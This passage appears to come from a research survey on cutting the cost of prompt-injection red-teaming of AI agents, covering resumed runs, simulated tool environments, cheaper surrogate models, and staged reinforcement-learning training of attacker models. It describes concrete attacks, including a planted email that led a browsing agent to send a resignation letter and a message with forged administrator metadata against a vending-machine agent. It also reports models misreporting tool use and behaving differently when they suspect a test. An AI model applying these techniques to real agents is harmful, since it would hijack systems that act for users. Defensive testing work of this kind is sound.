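Nobody attacked these agents, and such accuracy figures would mean little in red-teaming. If 3% of attacks work, a classifier that always predicts failure is 97% accurate but identifies none of the attacks that work. The useful measure is the share of working attacks that the stopping rule would stop before they succeed.

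A predictor can also be overconfident about a particular agent. Cao (2026), in *Testing-Driven Reliability Audit of Trajectory-Based Early Outcome Prediction for LLM Agents*, tested a predictor of the same design on agents that were missing from its training data. The audit found no broad differences between agents, but the predictor was still overconfident by about 14 percentage points when it predicted success for GPT-5-mini, and by about 11 when it predicted failure for Claude Opus 4.6. In a red-teaming campaign, overconfident predictions of failure would lead testers to discard working attacks.

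A team can measure how many successes it loses by stopping runs early if it lets some of those runs finish. *Divergent Paths* (2026), which stops training runs early, does this in some of its experiments to keep part of the training signal unbiased. In the 40-step example, finishing a random quarter of the runs that would otherwise stop after five calls raises the average cost from $0.13 to $0.20. Each late success among the finished runs then counts as about four, because only a quarter of these runs finish.

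### How resumed results compare with whole runs

A resumed run measures how often an attack works once the agent has reached it. To estimate the success rate for the whole task, the tester must multiply that rate by the share of full runs in which the agent reaches the attack. If the agent opens the page that the attack would poison in 8 of 10 clean runs, and 20% of resumed attacks succeed, the estimate is 16%.

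Liao and colleagues tested attacks on 50 tasks, starting the agent both at the beginning of each task and on the page with the injection. To place the agent on that page, they used prepared actions rather than restoring one of its earlier runs. The attack succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet in all 50 tasks when the agent started on that page, but in only 25 when it started from the beginning. For OpenAI's Operator, with every request for confirmation approved, the success rates were 94% and 42%. The researchers had picked these tasks because attacks on them had worked especially well in earlier tests that started on the page, so the comparison probably exaggerates the gap.

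Navigation failures explain only some of the unsuccessful runs. Claude failed to reach the injection in 15 of its 25 unsuccessful runs, and Operator in 11 of its 29. Operator ignored the injection in another 16. The newer Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.6 had no navigation failures, so these failures may matter less for current agents, at least on similar tasks.

Relying on one saved history also narrows the search, since an attack may work only after that sequence of steps. Nakash and colleagues compared 12 whole conversations per task with 8 whole conversations and 4 branches. Branching alone raised the number of failures found per 100,000 tokens from 13.6 to 15.1, but lowered the number of tasks in which failures were found from 78 to 75. When they also varied the simulated user's reply at each branch, the figures rose to 16.2 failures and 81 tasks. These were ordinary customer service failures,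 and the differences in task counts are small. Still, a red team would do well to save several clean runs of each task and rerun successful attacks from the beginning.

### Attacks that a resumed run misses

Some attacks change where the agent goes, such as a search listing written to draw it to a hostile page. A run saved on that page can't be used to test the listing. The tester has to save the run before the search results arrive, so each test has to run more of the task.

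Other attacks need several exposures. The emergency-contact attack combined an email, a Slack message and a calendar note, each of which looked harmless. Wallace and colleagues' procedure would not cover this combination because their attacker can edit only a single tool result or a set of files. *Conartist* (2026), which automates multi-step deception of computer-using agents, also lists uncertain injection timing as a difficulty. The tester can save the run before the first exposure and plant the later pieces in the environment. But if the pieces appear at steps 5, 15 and 25 of the 40-step task, each attempt must resume from step 5 and read 97% of the input tokens of a whole run.

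*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes memory poisoning, in which an attacker changes what an agent stores and so affects its behaviour in later sessions. To test this, the team has to finish the first session, keep the agent's memory and run a second task. With two 40-step tasks, an attempt would cost about $1.40, more than a whole run of the first task. Because the team may not know which follow-up task will trigger the stored text, it can save the state again after the first session and try several from there.

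## Replacing the live environment with a simulated one

A red team can use a simulated environment when a live service can't be restored between attempts or when an attack on it could do real harm. The real target agent still makes the decisions, but its tools read and change made-up data. The next section covers replacing the target's own model with a cheaper one.

### Four kinds of environment

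The table lists the options from most to least realistic. Many test environments combine them, for example by running real code in a container while a language model simulates the replies of outside services.

| Environment | Cost to build | Cost per run | Resetting | Typical errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live services | Low: test accounts and permissions | The service's fees and usage limits | Slow or impossible | Results change when the service changes |
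| Working replicas | High: a copy of each application | Ordinary computing | Quick, from a saved state | Missing functions, defences and other users |
| Programmed tools with stored state | Moderate: a program for each tool | Almost nothing | Reload the data | Simplified behaviour and thin background content |
| Replies written by a language model | Low: tool descriptions and a starting state | A model call for each tool call | Start a new history | Contradictions, made-up rules and wrong records |

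Live services take little work to set up, but testing agents on them requires care. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* that an unreleased model acting on live systems could cause the leaks and damage that the test is supposed to predict.

Chen and colleagues built DTap, a platform with more than 50 working replicas of services across 14 domains, including Gmail, Slack, PayPal and Salesforce. Each replica has its own interface, server software and database, and its tools have the same names, descriptions, inputs and reply formats as those agents use on the real service. Testers can reset a replica to any saved state and run many copies at once. Separate injection tools plant the attacker's text in places an outsider could reach, such as an incoming email or a product review. A program then checks the final state for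 outcomes such as an unauthorised payment.

The project took 17 specialists a total of about 16,000 hours over 20 months, plus $120,000 in API charges. These totals include producing and checking 6,682 benchmark tasks, so each replica took at most about 320 hours on average. Chen and colleagues expect results to transfer to the real services because the interfaces match. Matching interfaces are a good reason to expect the agent to behave similarly, but a copy of an email service's interface may not include its spam filter, and the replicas cover only the functions that agents commonly use.

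Programmed tools, like those in AgentDojo, are simpler. The same call on the same data gives the same reply, and each run costs almost nothing beyond the agent itself. Writing hundreds of these tools by hand is slow, but software can now generate them. EnvScaler automatically produced 191 programmed environments, and *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui et al., 2026) used them as test material. A team that generates its tools this way pays for the model's work once instead of on every attempt.

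The most fully simulated environments have no program behind the tools. In ToolEmu (2023), an early example, a language model generated the tools' replies. *SafeAgent* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) later drew test scenarios from ToolEmu's 144 tasks.

Jung, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *X-AgentRed*, used the same approach on a much larger scale. They simulated 914 tools across 30 services, from 125 tools for the project tracker Jira to one for a command line. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote every reply and updated the state of each service. They looked for harm that arises when an agent carries out harmless requests across several services, and prompt injection is only one of its twelve possible causes. They tested each of four target models in 250 scenarios, and two judge models agreed that harm occurred in 192 of the 1,000 scenarios.

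Simulation on this scale takes many model calls. Runs averaged 23.2 tool calls, so 1,000 runs needed about 23,000 generated replies. Jung and colleagues report that preparing the tests took 22.1 model calls per scenario, not counting the runs themselves.

On long tasks, a simulated environment can cost as much as the agent. In the earlier 100-step example, the tool results contain about 100,000 tokens. A real service doesn't charge by the token to produce them, but generating them with Claude Opus 5.5 would cost about $2. Having the simulator reread the whole history before each reply would add about $2.30 with caching. The cost per attempt would rise from $3.32 to between $5.30 and $7.60.

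### How a language model produces a tool's reply

A programmed tool works from a stored state:

(new state, reply) = tool(current state, call)

A basic model-based simulator works from text instead:

reply = model(tool descriptions, starting state, history of calls and replies, new call)

The model simulating the environment has to infer the current state from everything that has happened since the start of the rollout. Some systems, including X-AgentRed, also have the model record its changes to the state.

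*Simulating Environments with Reasoning Models for Agent Training* (Li, Inan et al., 2025) describes a simulator of this kind, called Simia. Its prompt contains the tool descriptions, the reply format, the history and one example run. In the paper's illustration, a customer-service agent looks up a customer whose profile is not in the prompt. The simulator reuses the reservation details it has and makes up a plausible email address, birth date and payment card.

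The simulator has to keep its made-up details consistent. If the agent looks up the same customer again 30 steps later, the simulator must find its earlier reply in a long history and repeat it. It must also account for every change since then, so that a deleted file disappears from its folder and a refund shows up in the balance. If two replies contradict each other, both remain in the history, and later replies may follow either. Liu and colleagues call the silent loss of earlier changes "state drift".

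Training can work despite some of these errors. Li and colleagues fine-tuned the small model Qwen3-8B on Simia's simulated runs, and its average score on a customer-service benchmark rose from 23.8 to 49.3. These errors matter more in red-teaming, because a finding may depend on a single reply in a single run.

### How accurate the simulated state is

Liu and colleagues measured accuracy one step at a time. They gave each model the exact current state, the agent's call and the tool's code, and asked it to predict the tool's reply and all resulting changes to the state. They then ran the code and compared the results with the model's prediction. The table shows results from a test with 100 cases per row.

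| Changes caused by the call | Gemini 3.1 Pro: reply correct | Gemini 3.1 Pro: state correct | All seven models: state correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 61% | 100% | 98–100% |
| 1 | 95% | 81% | 53–81% |
| 2 | 90% | 39% | 22–39% |
| 5 | 87% | 5% | 1–6% |
| 7 | 89% | 24% | 6–24% |
| 12 | 45% | 8% | 0–10% |

The models were almost always right when a call changed nothing, but accuracy fell steeply as the number of changes grew. Accuracy partly recovered at seven changes, possibly because the updates were repetitive, such as blocking seven consecutive dates in a calendar. Repetitive updates explained a similar rise in the original 400-case test. Turning on the models' reasoning modes in that test only raised the share of correct states on calls that changed something from 10–23% to 19–25%.

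The simulated reply was often correct even when the simulated state was wrong. At five changes, Gemini's reply matched the real one in 87% of cases, while the state was right in only 5%. The agent would see nothing unusual and carry on, but a judge that inspected the simulated records might give the wrong verdict.

Exact matching counts a reply as wrong if its wording or format differs, which explains some of the low scores in that column. About a quarter of the failures with three or more changes involved values such as clock times, which a model can't know without running the code. Many of these errors would not affect an attack.

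In other respects the test was easier than real use, because the models had the tool's code and were given a correct state at every step. A simulator of an outside service usually doesn't have the service's code, and its mistakes accumulate. The best result in the table was 81% on single-change calls. If a simulator had that chance of handling each call correctly, independently of the others, its state would be fully correct after ten such calls only 12% of the time.

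A small model can serve as a simulator. Liu and colleagues trained one with 4 billion parameters that got the state right in 45.3% of the original cases, compared with 42.3% for the best large model without reasoning. But it was right only 2% of the time when a call made five changes. A better solution is to have a program store whatever the attacker's goal and the judge depend on, such as messages, payments and files. The model then writes only the surrounding text, such as web pages and background emails.

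### Attacks refined in simulation

OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes an attacker model that tests prompt injections in a simulator. Its target is the agent in the Atlas web browser, which can click and type for the user. OpenAI trained the attacker with reinforcement learning, rewarding successful attacks. Before submitting a final injection, the attacker can send a candidate to the simulator, which runs the agent as if it had encountered the injection. The attacker receives the agent's full reasoning and actions, revises the text, and can repeat the process several times.

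An outside attacker would get less feedback, since OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning. In one attack, a planted email led the agent to send the user's resignation to the chief executive when the user had asked for an out-of-office reply. OpenAI also reports attacks that steered the agent through harmful tasks of tens or hundreds of steps. The findings led OpenAI to train a new version of the agent and release it to all Atlas users. The announcement doesn't report how often the simulator's predictions matched the live browser's behaviour.

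Wallace and colleagues report a case in which attacks did carry over. The company Andon Labs had set up a vending machine in OpenAI's office, run by an AI agent that talked to customers on Slack, set prices and ordered stock. GPT-Red received a description of the system and a simulation to practise on, but had incomplete knowledge of the agent's model and software. It had three objectives:

- Cut the price of an expensive item to the 50-cent minimum.
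- Order a new item worth at least $100 and offer it for 50 cents.
- Cancel another customer's order.

After trying many messages in simulation, GPT-Red achieved all three against the production system. Its attack used false metadata to make a message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

This result proves that an attack refined in simulation can work on a live agent, but it doesn't show how often that happens. The three objectives shared one target and one attacker, so they were not independent trials. Even if they had been, a true transfer rate of only 37% would produce three successes out of three about one time in twenty. The result also doesn't show whether GPT-Red discarded other messages in simulation that would have worked on the real machine.

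### False findings and hidden weaknesses

An attack that works in a simulator may fail on the real system, which wastes the time of whoever tries to fix it. A simulator can also hide a real weakness, which is more dangerous because nobody then looks for it.

A simulation that lacks the live system's defences can produce false findings. OpenAI tested its models on an internal copy of the IPI Arena competition, and Wallace and colleagues warn that the copy inflated success rates because it lacked the protections around a deployed model.

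Model-written replies add further causes of error. Liu and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3.2 to simulate an analysis of Toyota's shares, and it added a complete, unrequested analysis of Sony. In an attack, made-up content like this could supply the file or password the attacker wanted. The planted text can also affect the simulator, which reads it as part of the history. If the text includes a claim that an administrator has approved a payment, the simulator may generate a matching approval record.

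Zhou and colleagues tell their simulator what harm the scenario should lead to, because they want risky examples for training. In a red-teaming campaign, a simulator with the same information could steer the agent towards failure, so testers should leave the attacker's goal out of the simulator's prompt.

Searching makes false findings more likely, because an attacker that tests hundreds of candidates in the same simulator will tend to select those that exploit the simulator's mistakes. Successful attacks from a long search may therefore transfer less well to the live environment than an average candidate that worked on its first attempt.

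A simulator can hide an agent's weaknesses by inventing rules. In another of Liu and colleagues' cases, a tool should have accepted three wildlife sightings. Three models simulating the tool rejected them for supposedly invalid latitudes, and a fourth labelled them duplicates recorded within a minute of each other, although they were more than eleven days apart. If a simulated bank wrongly rejected a payment in this way, a working attack would look like a failure.

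Two studies from 2026 measured how often simulated results held up in reality, although neither involved attacks. *SimVerity* (Zhan, Li and colleagues, 2026) ran the same smart-home commands in a simulator and on real lights watched by a camera. All 240 trials passed in the simulator, but the camera recorded 42 failures (17.5%). These lasted less than a second, so a later check would have missed them. A second simulator agreed with the first on every case both covered, and only the physical measurements exposed the errors they shared. A red team that adds a second simulator may likewise learn very little about the real system.

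Williams and colleagues used simulated conversations to forecast how often OpenAI's models would misbehave with real users. Most forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a browser tool as a calculator but acts as if it had searched the web. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000, but the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. The largest errors came mainly from differences between the simulated and real environments. Without those differences, the largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. The researchers suspect a mismatch in their software, which they have since fixed. A red team could easily make the same kind of error without noticing, since it usually has no real-world rate to compare with.

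### When the agent recognises a test

A simulated environment may also change the agent's behaviour because the agent can tell it is being tested. Williams and colleagues had GPT-5.2 classify records of its own runs as real use or tests. It labelled at least 98.9% of runs from traditional evaluations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations, often because of obvious signs such as exam-style questions.

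That measures what a model can detect when asked, which may be more than it notices while working. In alignment tests, however, GPT-5.2's reasoning included mentions of being evaluated in 1.2% to 26.8% of samples, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. An agent that suspects a test may be more careful than usual, which hides weaknesses from the red team, or it may decide that no real person can be hurt and follow an instruction it would otherwise refuse.

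More realistic tool replies leave fewer signs. Williams and colleagues simulated the work of OpenAI's internal coding agents and gave the simulator four aids:

- the tool replies from the original run
- the code as it stood at the time, in a container where the simulator could run commands
- a database of past tool calls and replies
- read-only access to network services

A detector based on GPT-5.4 compared a real and a simulated continuation of the same task to pick the real one. It wrongly picked the simulated one 11.6% of the time when the simulator had no aids, and 49.5% of the time when the simulator had all four. Random guessing would be wrong 50% of the time.

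A red team can run the same test on attack-free runs before it starts a campaign, though an outside team may lack the logs that made this simulator convincing. Passing doesn't prove the replies are accurate, since a made-up file list can look authentic and still be wrong.

### Confirming results on the real system

Because every simulator makes both kinds of error, a team should check some of its findings and some of its failed attempts in the real environment. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), a system that generates safety tests for agents, proposes moving from simulation to real use in stages. Testers first add uncertainty and tool failures to the simulator. They then run selected scenarios in staging copies of real applications, with the actual programming interfaces. Finally, they run limited, monitored tests in real workflows, where a person approves any action with serious consequences.

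The check itself could work as follows:

1. Fix the simulator, the rule for success and the sample sizes before looking at any real results.
2. Set up accounts that the team owns, and replace each harmful goal with a harmless equivalent, such as sending a marked file to the team's own address. Keep the planted text where no outsider's agent will read it.
3. Run the tasks without an attack in both environments, to check that the agent reaches the injection point about equally often.
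4. Draw a random sample of findings, counting repeats of one technique once, and a separate random sample of failed attempts.
5. Run each sampled attack several times in both environments. Otherwise, ordinary variation between runs will look like simulator error.
6. Record each result as a success, a failure or no verdict. If a log is missing or the service was down, the result is no verdict. Zhan and colleagues follow this rule in their smart-home tests so that missing evidence never counts as agreement.
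7. Find the cause of each mismatch, correct the simulator and test the correction on a new sample.

Suppose 1,000 different attacks produce 40 successes and 960 failures in simulation. The team tests 20 of the successes on the real system, and 14 (70%) work. It also tests 100 of the failures, and 2 (2%) work. If these rates hold for the whole campaign, 28 of the simulated successes and about 19 of the simulated failures would work on the real system. The simulator would then have missed about 40% of the working attacks, even though 98% of the attacks it marked as failures would also fail on the real system.

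The estimate of hidden attacks is rough. With 2 successes in a sample of 100, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 7%, or 2 to 68 hidden attacks. Even if none of the 100 had worked, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

The team can look for hidden weaknesses more efficiently by testing extra failures in which a simulated tool rejected the agent's harmful call, since the simulator may have invented the rule behind the rejection. It should report these extra failures separately, because including them would exaggerate the rate of hidden weaknesses among failures in general.

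At the 100-step prices above, running each of these 120 attacks three times would cost about $1,200 on the real system and at least $1,900 in the simulator, compared with at least $5,300 for the original search. Staff time may cost more, since someone has to restore the live accounts after each run.

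## Searching against a cheaper or weaker model first

Simulating the environment does not reduce the cost of running the target's own model. A team can reduce that cost by doing part of its search on a surrogate target, which uses a cheaper or weaker model in place of the real one. The tools, instructions and surrounding software should stay the same, so that only the model differs.

A team can search for attacks on a surrogate model and replay the successful ones on the real target. A team that trains its own attacker can also start training against a weaker surrogate, because an attacker that never succeeds has nothing to learn from.

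### When replaying attacks saves money

Let c again be the cost of an attempt and p its chance of success, with s marking the surrogate and t the real target. A success on the surrogate costs c_s/p_s on average, and replaying it once on the real target adds c_t. If a share τ of the replayed attacks work (the transfer rate), then:

cost per finding = (c_s/p_s + c_t) / τ

Attacking the real target directly costs c_t/p_t per finding. The two methods cost the same when:

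τ = p_t × (1 + c_s/(p_s × c_t))

Suppose an attempt on the real target costs $5 and works 1% of the time, while an attempt on the surrogate costs $0.20 and works 5% of the time. Searching directly on the target then costs $500 per finding. Each surrogate success costs $4 to find and $5 to replay on the target, so if 10% of them transfer, each finding costs $90. The two methods cost the same if 1.8% transfer. Further reruns to confirm a finding cost the same with either method.

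In this example, the transfer rate matters more than the surrogate's price. Of the $90, $50 pays for replays on the real target, so even a free surrogate would save only $40 more. If the transfer rate were below 1%, a free surrogate would save nothing, because a replayed attack would be no more likely to succeed than a new one. The break-even transfer rate changes little at the prices of long runs. On the OSWorld 2.0 tasks, a run cost $2.4 with MiniMax M3 and $76.1 with Claude Opus 4.8. At those prices and the same assumed success rates, the break-even transfer rate would be 1.6%.

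A team can estimate the transfer rate with a small pilot. In the example, finding and replaying 50 surrogate successes costs $450, less than one finding from direct search. If the true rate is 10%, at least one replay will almost certainly work. If none does, the rate could still be as high as 6%, so it is much easier to confirm that a surrogate is useful than to rule it out.

Some replays fail by chance. When Dziemian and colleagues reran successful attacks from the IPI Arena competition, many failed on the same model they had broken before. Suppose 20% of surrogate successes can work on the real target, but each works half the time. Replaying each one once gives the 10% transfer rate in the example. Replaying the failed attacks a second time also costs $90 per additional finding, and it raises the number of findings by half. A third replay would cost $170 per additional finding.

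### Measured transfer rates

Attacks transfer much better from robust models to weak ones than in the other direction, which limits the value of a cheap, weak surrogate. Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks on all 13 models from the competition and two others. The 44 attacks that had broken Claude Opus 4.5, the most robust model, worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. Of the attacks that had broken the open model Qwen3 VL 235B, none worked on Opus 4.5 and 1% worked on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Contestants could adapt a successful attack from one model for use on another, which may have inflated all these rates.

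Attacks found on a robust surrogate transfer better but take more attempts to find. Attacks on Sonnet 4.5 worked on Opus 4.5 at least 12% of the time, but only about 1% of attempts on Sonnet succeeded in the competition, compared with 0.5% on Opus. At these rates, searching on Sonnet first would save money only if an attempt on it cost less than about 23% of an attempt on Opus. At equal prices, it would cost about four times as much per finding as attacking Opus directly.

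Korgul, Yang and colleagues (2025) ran the same 630 combinations of task and attack on six models in *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents*, which allows a cleaner comparison. The agents worked on copies of sites such as Gmail and LinkedIn, and an attack succeeded if the agent clicked a planted button or link. 80 attacks succeeded against GPT-5 and 273 against DeepSeek-R1. Of these, 71 worked on both models, so the transfer rate was 26% from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5 (71 of 273) and 89% in the other direction (71 of 80).

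The table compares five surrogates for GPT-5 using these results. Some counts are calculated from the published transfer rates. The last column assumes that an attempt on the surrogate costs a tenth as much as one on GPT-5.

| Surrogate | Attacks that worked on it, out of 630 | Transfer rate to GPT-5 | Share of GPT-5's 80 weaknesses found | Cost per finding, in GPT-5 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
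| None (direct search) | – | – | 80 of 80 | 7.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 128 | 56% | 72 of 80 | 2.7 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 104 | 57% | 59 of 80 | 2.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 171 | 38% | 65 of 80 | 3.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 192 | 33% | 63 of 80 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 273 | 26% | 71 of 80 | 4.7 |

Every surrogate would have saved money at that price, but each would have missed between 8 and 21 of GPT-5's weaknesses. Llama 4 Maverick had the highest transfer rate but missed the most, so a high transfer rate doesn't guarantee good coverage. It completed only 22% of the ordinary tasks, so some attacks may have failed on it only because it couldn't operate the website well enough to carry them out. This could be a serious problem on long tasks, where a weak model may fail before it reaches the planted text. One remedy is to save the target's run at the injection point and have the surrogate continue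 from there.

The savings also depend on the assumed price of an attempt on Claude Sonnet 3.7. If it were the same as the price of an attempt on GPT-5, each finding would cost as much as 10.5 GPT-5 attempts, which is more than with direct search.

A surrogate from the same model family sometimes works well. Hofer and colleagues used gradients from the small open model Qwen3-4B to build attack text token by token, and kept scenarios where the text worked on that model. The attacks succeeded 22% to 36% of the time on larger Qwen models, but less than 2% of the time on GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Attacks optimized for many tasks at once transferred better than single-task ones. Between Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-32B, the success rate fell from 47.5% to 36% for multi-task attacks and from 61.3% to 24.7% for single-task attacks.

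Wen, Zharmagambetov and colleagues (2025) show in *RL Is a Hammer and LLMs Are Nails* that an attacker that works on a smaller model may fail on a larger one from the same family. They trained attacker models and tested them on the InjecAgent benchmark. An attacker trained against the 8-billion-parameter version of Meta-SecAlign, a model built to resist prompt injection, succeeded 99% of the time against the 70-billion-parameter version. But an attacker that succeeded 92% of the time against GPT-5-mini never succeeded against GPT-5.

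Attacks optimized on small models can work against the strongest ones. *SEAL* (2026), which attacks agents through poisoned tools, reports that one of its two kinds of trigger, optimized on small Qwen or Llama models, stayed effective against GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5. Attacks optimized on Qwen transferred well to Llama models, but those optimized on Llama, which was easier to attack, transferred less well to Qwen. This matches the pattern in the other studies.

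All these rates come from short tasks or from tests that count only an early step. Korgul and colleagues stopped runs after at most 35 steps and counted the first click as success. Nobody has published transfer rates for attacks that need an agent to carry out a long series of harmful actions, so a team testing such attacks would have to measure its own.

### The cold-start problem

A surrogate can also help train an attacker. In *Climbing the Hill*, Yin and colleagues train a small attacker model by reinforcement learning. For each scenario, the attacker writes a group of K candidate attacks, and each one gets a rollout. A success earns a reward of 1 and a failure earns 0. Training then adjusts the attacker to make candidates that scored above the group's average more likely.

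If all K candidates fail, every reward equals the average and the attacker learns nothing about which attacks work. The same is true if all K succeed. When each candidate has a chance s of success, the probability that a group contains both successes and failures is:

1 − (1 − s)^K − s^K

The table shows what this means for groups of eight. The last column uses the cost of the earlier 100-step run, $3.32.

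| Chance of success, s | Groups with both outcomes | Rollouts per useful group | Cost per useful group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.8% | about 1,000 | $3,300 |
| 0.01 | 7.7% | about 100 | $340 |
| 0.1 | 57% | 14 | $47 |
| 0.5 | 99% | 8 | $27 |
| 0.99 | 7.7% | about 100 | $340 |

Larger groups don't solve the problem. When s is very small, doubling K doubles both the chance that a group is useful and the number of rollouts in it, so the attacker still needs about 1/s rollouts per useful group. A target can also be too weak (last row), because an attacker that almost always wins against it learns little more.

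When Yin and colleagues trained their attacker directly against GPT-5.6-Luna or the more robust GPT-5.6-Terra, it never succeeded, even with a training method designed for rare successes. They call this the cold-start problem.

Wen and colleagues had run into the same problem earlier with older models. An attacker trained only against the small model Llama-3.1-8B succeeded against it every time but never against GPT-4o. Further training on a stronger model didn't help, because the attacker had become too specialized. They then trained an attacker against both models at once, with partial reward for breaking either one, and it succeeded 98% of the time against GPT-4o. Yin and colleagues tried this approach on the two GPT-5.6 models, again with Llama-3.1-8B as the easy target, and had a 0% success rate against both.

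### Training against a sequence of targets

Yin and colleagues trained one attacker against a series of increasingly robust targets. The attacker started each stage with what it had learned in the previous one. Only the target changed between stages, while the attacker's instructions, the training method and the scenarios stayed the same. They trained it on the GitHub scenarios in AgentDyn and tested it on all 560 scenarios, with ten candidates for each.

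| Training sequence | ASR@1 / ASR@10 on GPT-5.6-Luna | ASR@1 / ASR@10 on GPT-5.6-Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Directly against the tested model | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| GPT-4o-mini, then Luna | 0.4% / 1.4% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna | 66.3% / 87.5% | – |
| GPT-5-nano, then Terra | – | 0.9% / 1.6% |
| GPT-5-nano, then Luna, then Terra | 69.6% / 93.8% | 18.3% / 45.0% |

Attack success depended almost entirely on the choice of stages. Starting with GPT-4o-mini instead of GPT-5-nano reduced ASR@10 on Luna from 87.5% to 1.4%, and skipping Luna reduced ASR@10 on Terra from 45.0% to 1.6%.

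The attacks suggest why GPT-4o-mini was a poor first target. In the example that Yin and colleagues examine, the attacker trained on it wrote text that openly cancelled the user's task, a kind of conflict that robust models learn to reject. The attacker trained on GPT-5-nano kept the user's task and presented the harmful action as a prerequisite for it, and the later stages refined this approach. Training on GPT-4o-mini had reinforced a technique that would not work against stronger models, so a first target needs to have a weakness that the next target shares.

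To check whether the attacker is ready for a new training stage, Yin and colleagues first test it on the next target without updating it. If some attacks succeed, training can begin. If none do, they look for an easier target to train on first. The attacker trained only on GPT-5-nano made 1,800 attempts against Terra, ten in each of 180 scenarios, and all of them failed. After the Luna stage, 1.9% of attempts succeeded, and 6.1% of the scenarios had at least one success, which was enough for the attacker to start learning.

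These figures also show that the early signal can be uneven. If s were 0.019 in every scenario, the formula would predict that about 17% of groups of ten contain both outcomes. At most 6.1% did, because the successes came from only 11 of the 180 scenarios. The attacker therefore needed at least 160 rollouts per useful group at first, about three times as many as the average success rate implies.

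On long tasks, the check itself may be expensive. At $3.32 per run, 1,800 attempts would cost about $6,000. A team can stop as soon as it has successes in several scenarios, so it pays the full amount only when the attacker is not ready. Even if all 1,800 attempts fail, the success rate could still be about 0.1%, but the table above shows how little an attacker would learn at that rate.

An attacker can also get a learning signal without a weaker target. In *Learning to Inject*, Chen, Zhang and Tramèr (2026) ask a feedback model whether each new attack looks more likely to work than the best one so far, and add its estimated probability to the reward. Two failed attacks can then earn different rewards. With up to 260 attempts per scenario, the method broke 58% of AgentDojo scenarios against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 11.5% against GPT-5-nano. The extra signal depends on how accurate the feedback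 model's estimates are, and an attacker that never succeeds may just learn to write attacks that this model rates highly. GPT-5-nano was only the first stage in Yin and colleagues' sequence, so these results don't show that the method would work against GPT-5.6-Terra.

### Using the trained attacker on other models

Yin and colleagues then tested the attacker from the three-stage sequence on six models that were not used in its training. Its ASR@10 was highest against DeepSeek V4 Flash, at 95.4%, and lowest against Gemini 3.6 Flash, at 21.8%. Against GPT-6-Luna it was 47.3%. The untrained attacker scored zero on five of the six models and 0.2% on Muse Spark 1.2. The trained attacker also broke 29.9% of AgentDojo scenarios against Terra within ten attempts.

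The attacker wrote new attacks for every scenario, so its skill in writing them carried over, rather than the attacks themselves. These percentages are not transfer rates in the sense of the break-even formula, because they don't show whether a particular text works when replayed on a second model.

Even modest success on a new model gives the attacker a starting point for more training. On Muse Spark 1.2, further training raised the attacker's ASR@10 from 35.5% to 82.3%. It then reached 73.9% on the next version, Muse Spark 1.3, without training on it, compared with 22.0% before the extra training. A developer testing successive versions of its own agent could therefore save many attempts by reusing its attacker. On GPT-5.6-Sol, the most robust model in its family, the attacker reached 7.3%. That is slightly higher than its score on Terra just before the Terra training stage, but Yin and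 colleagues couldn't afford to train against Sol. A later section covers when such training is worth the cost.

### Weaknesses that the surrogate does not share

Wallace and colleagues trained an early version of the GPT-Red attacker against nine fixed models, then replayed the attacks it had found against each model on the other eight. The attacks did not always transfer, and the researchers conclude that GPT-Red had learned to probe each model and tailor its attacks to that model's weaknesses. When they trained with a single defender, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of attacks.

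This is compatible with Yin and colleagues' results. Their attacker writes its candidates without access to the target's responses, so it must rely on techniques that work widely. GPT-Red revises its candidates after trying them on the target. Repeated revision against a surrogate probably makes an attack more specific to that surrogate, although neither team tested this directly.

Replaying attacks that worked on the surrogate can find only weaknesses that the two models share. If the target has a weakness that the surrogate lacks, an attack on it fails on the surrogate and the team never replays it. A larger surrogate budget does not remove this bias. Few successful replays may mean that the target is robust, or only that its weaknesses differ from the surrogate's.

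Stopping at the first surrogate success makes this worse. Hofer and colleagues found that a generic claim of authority often broke Qwen3-4B on the first try. GPT-5 tended to ignore such claims, and the attacks that did break it fit in with the user's task instead of trying to override it. A search that stopped at Qwen's first failure would rarely have reached those attacks. It is better to keep searching until several different techniques have worked on the surrogate, and to replay examples of each.

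The team should also use some of its budget to try attacks on the target that failed on the surrogate. In Korgul and colleagues' data, 357 of the 630 attacks failed on DeepSeek-R1, and 9 of those worked on GPT-5. Randomly sampling the failures would therefore find one such attack in about 40 attempts. That is five times as many attempts as direct search needs per finding, but replaying only DeepSeek-R1's successes would miss these attacks.

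## Dividing a fixed number of attempts among scenarios and search steps

Cheaper runs, simulated tools and surrogate targets let a team do more testing within its budget, but it can still make only a limited number of attempts on the real target. It has to decide how the attacker chooses each new candidate within a scenario, and when to abandon that scenario for another. The team faces these choices even when nobody trains an attacker in advance.

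### Search methods that need no training

With independent sampling, the attacker writes N candidates from the same scenario description without seeing any rollout results. All N rollouts can run at once, but the attacker may repeat the same mistake in every candidate.

*Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) introduces PAIR, an attack on chat models that uses feedback from failed attempts. An attacker model writes a prompt, the target replies and a judge scores whether the attack worked. After a failure, the attacker gets the prompt, reply and score, writes down what to improve and tries again. The target's context does not include earlier tries. PAIR runs 30 of these conversations, called streams, in parallel with up to three tries each, so it makes at most 90 attempts per harmful request. The researchers chose many short streams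 because most successes came on the first or second try. With more than 50 tries per stream, results got worse because the attacker started to repeat itself.

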